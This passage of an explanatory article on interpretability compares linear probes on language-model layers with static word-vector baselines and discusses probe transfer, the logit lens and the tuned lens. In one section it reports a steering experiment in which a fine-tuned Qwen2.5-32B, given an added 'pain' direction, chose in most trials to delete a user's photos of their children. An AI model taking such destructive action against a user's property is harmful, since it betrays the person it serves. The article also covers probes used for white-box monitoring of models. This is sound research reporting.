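To test for information finer than country, Barenholtz subtracted the country average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A probe that detects only the country would score zero. The correlation for latitude was 0.06 with GloVe, 0.10 with Llama-2's averaged input embeddings and 0.35 with its best hidden layer. Within centuries, correlations were low for every set of vectors, including 0.12 for Llama-2's hidden layer and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the layers mostly improve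 the sorting into countries and centuries, and that richer word associations could produce the same improvement.

The result for centuries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a blurred timeline would also fail this test. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is about 29 years. Llama-2's median error is 95 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 141 years if the errors follow a normal curve. Even if every prediction were the true year plus a random error of this size, the correlation within a century would be only

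$$\frac{29}{\sqrt{29^2+141^2}}\approx 0.20.$$

The low correlation confirms that the predictions are imprecise, but it doesn't show whether the model represents centuries as separate categories or has an inaccurate timeline.

A further experiment by Barenholtz shows that the hidden layer contains more detail about places than the first correlation suggests. The original probe was trained to minimise total error, which depends almost entirely on getting the country right. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23.

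Removing the part that static word vectors could also predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the order within countries therefore cannot be predicted linearly from the static word vectors. This is good evidence that the layers add some finer geographical information, although that information makes little difference to the overall $R^2$.

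Another approach is to leave out whole countries or periods when training the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark did this one country at a time. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position. If the model had a separate, unrelated direction for every country, a probe would have no information about a country missing from its training data. But directions for larger regions could produce the same result, and Gurnee and Tegmark considered it only weak evidence for a map.

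When Barenholtz left whole continents out of training, every probe did worse than always guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. For Llama-2, $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a hard test, since a probe trained without any places in the Americas has to extrapolate over half the globe.

The hidden layers predicted dates better than the static vectors did. When Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, word2vec and the entity vectors. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe. The transformers' activations thus preserve some order between periods that extends to an unfamiliar one, although their scores are low.

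Models' answers to questions show a similar contrast between coarse and fine knowledge. In *GPSBench* (2026), which tests models on GPS coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the country in 96.8% of cases but the exact city in 23.0%. A model could produce this pattern if it had a rough idea of where each place is, or if it knew only which region each place belongs to, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two either.

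Garg rechecked published probing claims about geography, truth, Othello boards and user demographics against a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Each concept therefore needs its own static baseline, because the result for one concept is weak evidence about another.

### Pain in averaged word vectors

For pain, Barenholtz used the original texts and the same method of computing directions, but replaced each activation with the average of the text's word vectors. The table compares the held-out AUC with the results for the 25 language models. The last column shows results for the pain direction on a separate set of texts about intense positive experiences, which Tagliabue and colleagues call the arousal set.

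| | Pain or matched control | Pain or arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of keywords | 0.73 | not tested |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 25 language models | 0.91 to 1.00 | separate in every model |

Much of the separation between pain and the matched controls is therefore available from vocabulary alone, including words that a keyword count misses. The weak performance of keywords was thus poor evidence against a lexical explanation. On the arousal set, however, the static vectors distinguish pain from fear and neutral events fairly well but often fail to distinguish it from excitement.

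The static vectors also reproduce a result that seemed to show the direction is specific to pain. The language models' pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with their fear direction. But calculating the pain direction involves subtracting controls that include the fear texts, which lowers the cosine. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting the same neutral texts, the cosine rose to 0.58. For GloVe, the two values are 0.05 and 0.61, so we can learn little about the models from their low cosine.

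In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues responded with tests in which the vocabulary is less informative. They used 420 short conversations, including some with hostility towards the model and others in which the user described their own suffering. In the language models, the hostile conversations scored on average 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than those about the user's suffering. For four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

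They also rewrote 60 hostile conversations so that the user aimed the same words at themselves, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average of the word vectors barely changed, but the models' scores on the pain direction fell by 0.39 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the type of insult. This is their most convincing answer to Barenholtz because the vocabulary stays almost constant, so the drop shows that the layers add information about who the words are aimed at.

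The effect remained when the team swapped the roles, so that the assistant was hostile and the user was about to reply. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next, and the effect does not show that it represents the model's own pain. The team considers none of its tests of this question conclusive.

Both papers also used word vectors from outside the models. Averaging each model's own input embeddings would give a closer comparison, because it would show how much of the probed information is in the embedding table before any layer runs. The embedding-layer vector at the last token would not help, since every text ends with the same token, a colon.

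### What steering adds

Static word vectors are a baseline only for what a probe decodes. They produce no output, so they cannot test claims about how a representation affects behaviour. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model's predictions of a work's decade changed. Word associations may explain how the model acquired this information, but the experiment shows that later layers respond to it.

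Tagliabue and colleagues steered models by adding the pain direction to the residual stream. In neutral contexts, all 25 models produced expressions of distress, often about worthlessness and failure. The team then gave a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B a choice between two buttons, one that would delete the user's photos of their children and one that would delete the spam folder. It chose to delete the photos in 94% of trials with the pain direction, 19% with random directions of the same length and 0% without steering.

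This is strong evidence that the direction can affect behaviour, but it is less clear that the behaviour is related to pain. When the team asked the steered model which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it often named the harmful one both times. It also pressed a button described as giving free relief from pain less often than the unsteered model did. Strengthening a direction artificially also does not show that the model normally relies on it. In 140 conversations with hostile users and no added vector, the model never chose a button that would only delete the photos.

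Removing the pain directions had no visible effect on the replies of 24 of the 25 models. This is hard to interpret because the unaltered models had shown little distress that removal could reduce. Still, the directions' role in unaltered models is much less certain than the effect of adding them.

### Emotions without emotion words

Barenholtz could not repeat the emotion study exactly because Anthropic had not released its stories, and instead used stories that another researcher had generated with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the original instructions. These covered 12 emotions instead of 171. Removing the texts that broke the rules, almost always by naming an emotion, left 709 stories.

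Directions computed from averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on stories about new topics. Classifying these stories into 12 emotions with the same directions was correct 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. The static vector for the emotion's name reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 without any training stories.

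These scores are possible because banning a word does not remove the vocabulary that goes with it. In the original paper's example for "desperate", a man faces arrest, his wife has left him and he has lost his job. "Desperate" often appears near words for such events, so its static vector is similar to theirs.

Stories by a small model may use unusually stereotyped vocabulary, which would help the static vectors. Barenholtz therefore also tested Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.82 on all comments and 0.78 to 0.81 without those that contained an emotion word or a synonym, so the static vectors do not depend on the names of emotions. Barenholtz had no scores for Claude's hidden layers on the same texts, so these results do not show how much better those layers are.

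The same problem affects other studies that rely on the absence of emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes a set of 96 clinical vignettes that convey emotions without naming them, along with 96 neutral ones. On the emotional vignettes, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports perfect detection of emotion in the early to middle layers of Llama and Gemma models. Accuracy in identifying which of eight emotions was present was 1 to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words.

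The vignettes improve on a simple word ban because each emotion appears in three subject areas. Grief, for instance, can concern a career as well as a death, so a probe that detects only the topic should confuse the emotions. But the researchers checked the vocabulary with a keyword count, and the Reddit result shows that static vectors can succeed even when no emotion words remain. Averaged word vectors would be a better check on the perfect score than the keyword count.

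### A label that no single word determines

A small experiment in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) shows how a perfect score can mislead and how to design a better test. Leung trained linear probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives in short template sentences, using the average of the token vectors at each layer. None of the 48 test sentences contained an adjective from the training data, but the probe was still 100% accurate at the embedding layer because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar input vectors. Accuracy was also near 100% in the later layers, which could not improve on a perfect score.

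Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. A probe on averaged input embeddings cannot solve this task. Let $s$ be the score that the probe gives each word, and compare four phrases of equal length. To classify the positive phrases correctly, the probe needs

$$s(\text{very})+s(\text{wonderful})>t,\qquad s(\text{not})+s(\text{terrible})>t,$$

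for some threshold $t$. For the negative phrases, it needs

$$s(\text{very})+s(\text{terrible})<t,\qquad s(\text{not})+s(\text{wonderful})<t.$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives a total of more than $2t$ for the four word scores, but adding the second pair gives a total of less than $2t$, so no choice of scores satisfies all four inequalities.

In the experiment, probe accuracy was exactly 50% at the embedding layer, 88% after the fifth block and 100% after the eighth. With only 64 test sentences, the exact layer at which accuracy rises is uncertain, but the overall rise is far too large to be chance. The layers must have combined information from the words, since the average of the input vectors does not contain the answer.

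Barenholtz proposes a similar test for places and dates, using items whose true location or date differs from what the words in their names suggest. Moscow, Idaho, would be an example. Averaged word vectors would mix the associations of Idaho with those of the Russian capital, but if a hidden layer encoded which town was meant, a probe could recover the correct location from it.

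## Does a probe trained on one target work on another?

A concept can be decodable from two targets along different directions. Suppose that garment words lie near $(3,0)$ in one layer and all other words near $(-3,0)$. If a later layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the two groups move to $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. A probe trained on the later layer would separate them perfectly, but the first layer's probe, $w=(1,0)$, would do no better than chance on these rotated vectors.

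Training a separate probe on each target shows only whether the concept can be decoded from both. To test whether both encode it along the same direction, a researcher has to apply one target's probe to the other without retraining it.

### Testing a frozen probe

For a word-level concept and two targets A and B, the researcher splits the words and centres the vectors as in the earlier protocol for comparing targets. The test itself has three steps:

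1. Train a probe on A, check that it works on A's test words, and freeze it.
2. Apply the frozen probe to B's vectors for the test words.
3. Compare its score with that of a fresh probe trained on B and with those of a few hundred random directions.

AUC is a better measure here than accuracy, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the words. If all the scores are higher on B, every word may pass the frozen threshold, and accuracy drops to 50% even when the ranking is perfect. The share of B's decodable signal that transfers is then roughly

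$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{fresh}}-0.5}.$$

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the direction has reversed, not that the probe found nothing. The random directions show how far from 0.5 a score can get by chance. Chance scores can be far from 0.5 if, for example, word frequency dominates the vectors and garment words are rarer than the others.

The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether a probe trained on one target will work on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from those bases. The direction that separates the prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the derived models, but the probes' AUC on the original set of prompts changed by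 between −0.011 and +0.027.

A simple case shows why. If two classes are three standard deviations apart and the noise is the same in every direction, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction has

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.983 at 0 degrees, 0.959 at 35 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so 35 degrees is a close match.

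A probe may transfer to another target even when the two targets' probe directions are at right angles, because several directions can predict the same label. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-3-27B for how much the model prefers a task, estimated from its choices between pairs of tasks. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. Accuracy on similar tasks barely fell, but only the first direction worked on topics missing from the training data. A transfer test should therefore include new topics or word families.

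Transferring a probe from the rows of $U$ to activations takes extra care, because the rows are directions for reading a state, not states. In the earlier example, a column of $U$ is tripled and the matching entry of every final state is divided by three. The equivalent probe on the new rows has a third of the original weight for that column, so the product of that weight and the state's entry falls to a ninth of what it was. The difference between the mean garment row and the mean of the other rows triples in that column, so its dot product with the state does not change. The difference of means is therefore safer to transfer from $U$ to activations than the weights of a trained probe.

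### Between layers and between matrices

Gilg and colleagues also tested how well probes transfer between 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, using the activation at the marker that ends the user's message. A probe on layer 2 predicted preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, and the best probe, on layer 32, reached 0.825. Probes trained on any layer from about 26 onwards worked well on the other layers in that range. Probes trained on early layers did poorly on late layers and vice versa, and the directions of the early and late probes were close to orthogonal.

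So preference can be decoded from both early and late layers, but mostly along different directions. The early and late layers may encode the same information along different directions. Or the early probes may rely on something else that predicts preference, such as a task's topic, while the late ones detect how the model evaluates the task. The late probe also worked on new topics, with a correlation of 0.834, compared with 0.867 on familiar ones. Testing the early probes on new topics would help to decide between the two explanations.

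Transfer from $E$ to the layers is easier to achieve, because each block adds to the vector already there. For a probe with direction $w$,

$$w\cdot h_i^l = w\cdot E_{t_i} + w\cdot\big(h_i^l-E_{t_i}\big).$$

The first term is the probe's score for the token's row of $E$. The frozen probe will therefore work on early layers unless the blocks' outputs outweigh or cancel this term. Applying the probe to $h_i^l-E_{t_i}$ instead tests whether the blocks write the concept along the same direction.

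Transfer from $E$ to $U$ looks much less likely in an untied model, because Lopardo and colleagues found that the cosine between a token's two rows is near zero on average. A probe for a single concept could still transfer perfectly, though. If the two rows agreed on one direction that made up 1% of their squared length, and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be only about 0.01, but a probe along that direction could work on both matrices. None of the studies described here has tested this by applying a frozen concept probe from $E$ to $U$.

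### The logit lens

The best-known transfer test uses all the rows of $U$ at once. The model itself applies these rows to the final state, and the logit lens applies them to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^l)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^l)\big).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2. Many intermediate layers produced sensible predictions. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", one layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", while later layers predicted "oregressive". In most cases, the model's final prediction already ranked high by the middle layers.

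The logit lens leaves out everything that the later blocks add. This works if those blocks only refine a prediction that is already in the coordinates the unembedding matrix uses. Each block adds to the existing vector, so it doesn't have to change coordinates, but it could. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, which would make the lens useless.

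The logit lens fails on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) could not get interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens, and in most of the model's layers its average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

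They propose several causes for the logit lens's failures. Later blocks may add a roughly constant vector that the lens omits. A few activation entries with very high variance, which differ between layers, can also distort the result. Even without such entries, the covariance of a layer's activations differs more from the final layer's when more blocks separate the two. So a layer may contain information about the next token even when the logit lens fails there.

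### Learning a correction

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a learned matrix $A_l$ and adds a learned offset $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_i^l)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_i^l+b_l).$$

They trained one such pair per layer to match the model's own final predictions, without changing the model or $U$. In all the models they tested, the resulting predictions were much closer to the final ones than the logit lens's were. In the largest Pythia model, they also applied each layer's correction to the other layers. It usually worked well on nearby layers, and performance dropped more between layers whose activations had less similar covariances.

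The correction changes what a success means. Leaving out normalisation, the score for token $v$ is

$$U_v\cdot(A_l h+b_l)=(A_l^\top U_v)\cdot h+U_v\cdot b_l.$$

The direction applied to the layer is thus $A_l^\top U_v$, which can be very different from $U_v$. If a researcher fits $A_l$ for a single concept, a good score shows only that the information is present, which a new probe would also have shown. A map that works for the whole vocabulary is stronger evidence, because the same matrix has to work for tens of thousands of tokens. It shows that the two layers arrange tokens in related ways, but not that they share directions.

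A learned map can also add something that the layer has not yet computed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains that regression fits the best prediction of the final state, so the map can include concepts that later layers usually derive from the current state. If activations for "France" often lead to final states for "Paris", the map may turn "France" into "Paris". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this with the tuned lens, which tended to skip to the answer when a prompt required an unspoken intermediate step.

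This makes early readings hard to interpret. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens showed a model preparing to follow "best" with "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. The paper concludes that the computation was already present in the earlier layers, in rotated coordinates. That may be right, but the tuned lens is trained to anticipate the output, so it could make the computation appear to start too early.

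Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues instead derive the map from the model's own later layers. Their Jacobian lens replaces $A_l$ with

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{j}^{L}}{\partial h_{i}^{l}}\right],\qquad j\ge i,$$

the average effect that a small change at layer $l$ has on the final states at the same and later positions, measured on a thousand texts. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ leaves the vector unchanged. Success with $J_l$ links a direction to the output through the layers' actual effects instead of through a fit. But the readings were mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. According to the review, a version limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Much of the measured gain therefore came from including effects on later tokens, although the single-position version did seem better in earlier layers.

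Fitting a learned map on words unrelated to a probe's concept makes the transfer test more informative. If a frozen garment probe then works on mapped garment words, the map has captured a general relationship between the targets and not just the garment labels.

Another option is to describe each vector by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. On trivia tasks, probes had an average AUC of 0.966 within the same model but 0.480 when moved unchanged to the other. With 300 reference examples, the AUC between models rose to 0.940, so the two models encode the same information in different coordinates. For $E$ and $U$, the reference examples could be a few hundred tokens.

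### Reading the current token by mistake

In a model with tied weights, the logit lens can return the current token, which can be mistaken for a prediction of the next one. At the embedding layer, the lens compares the row for "suit" with every row of the same matrix, and the row usually matches itself best. If "suit" still ranks first a few layers later, that may be because the original row is still in the residual stream. The lens is much less likely to return the current token in an untied model, where it uses a separate output row for "suit".

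Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, which both have tied weights, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They do not attribute this to tying. Tying alone cannot explain it, because GPT-2 also has tied weights, and nostalgebraist found that the lens's top guesses there almost never matched the input after the first block. The input token still often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, and the rare word "plasma" stayed much closer to the top.

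The same mistake can affect concept probes. A garment direction computed from a tied matrix may give a high score at "suit" in "She filed a suit" because of the word itself, even if the model predicts no clothing-related words after it. Reading the activation at "a", before "suit" appears, avoids this.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) proposes a more general control, which subtracts the lens readings for two prompts with the same current token and the same predicted next token. For example, the model predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". In the late layers, the difference between the readings at "Japan" consisted of words for places on one side and words for money on the other. At the next token, "is", the predictions differ, and the difference consisted of names of capital cities and currencies instead.

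### Four possible results

If the probe from A works on A's own test words, the results on B can combine in four ways:

| Fresh probe on B | Frozen probe from A | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The concept is decodable from both targets, and one direction works for both. |
| works | fails | The label is decodable from both targets, but A's direction does not carry over. |
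| fails | fails | The concept is linearly decodable from A, and there is no evidence that it is from B. |
| fails | works | The concept is decodable from B after all, and the fresh probe missed it. |

When both probes work, the shared direction need not be the best one for either target or the only one.

If the transferred probe fails but a fresh one works, the next step is to try a map fitted on unrelated words. Without the fresh probe, a researcher could easily mistake the transferred probe's failure for a missing concept. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those for programming code and natural languages. Retraining them on the larger model restored their performance.

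This result is also unsurprising when A is a hidden layer and B is $U$, because a model can represent a concept without being about to express it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B supported a toxicity probe and which supported the next token. Removing the features that supported only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing those that supported only the token changed it every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. This separation is partly due to the design, because both groups excluded shared features. Removing the shared features lowered the probe's score and also changed the token in 38% of cases.

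If both probes fail on B, the concept may still be there in a nonlinear form. If only the frozen probe works, B's vectors may be noisy or there may be too few labelled words. A fresh probe may then overfit, while the frozen one uses a direction learned from cleaner vectors. This could plausibly happen when B is the input matrix of an untied model, because the rows of rare tokens keep much of their initial randomness.
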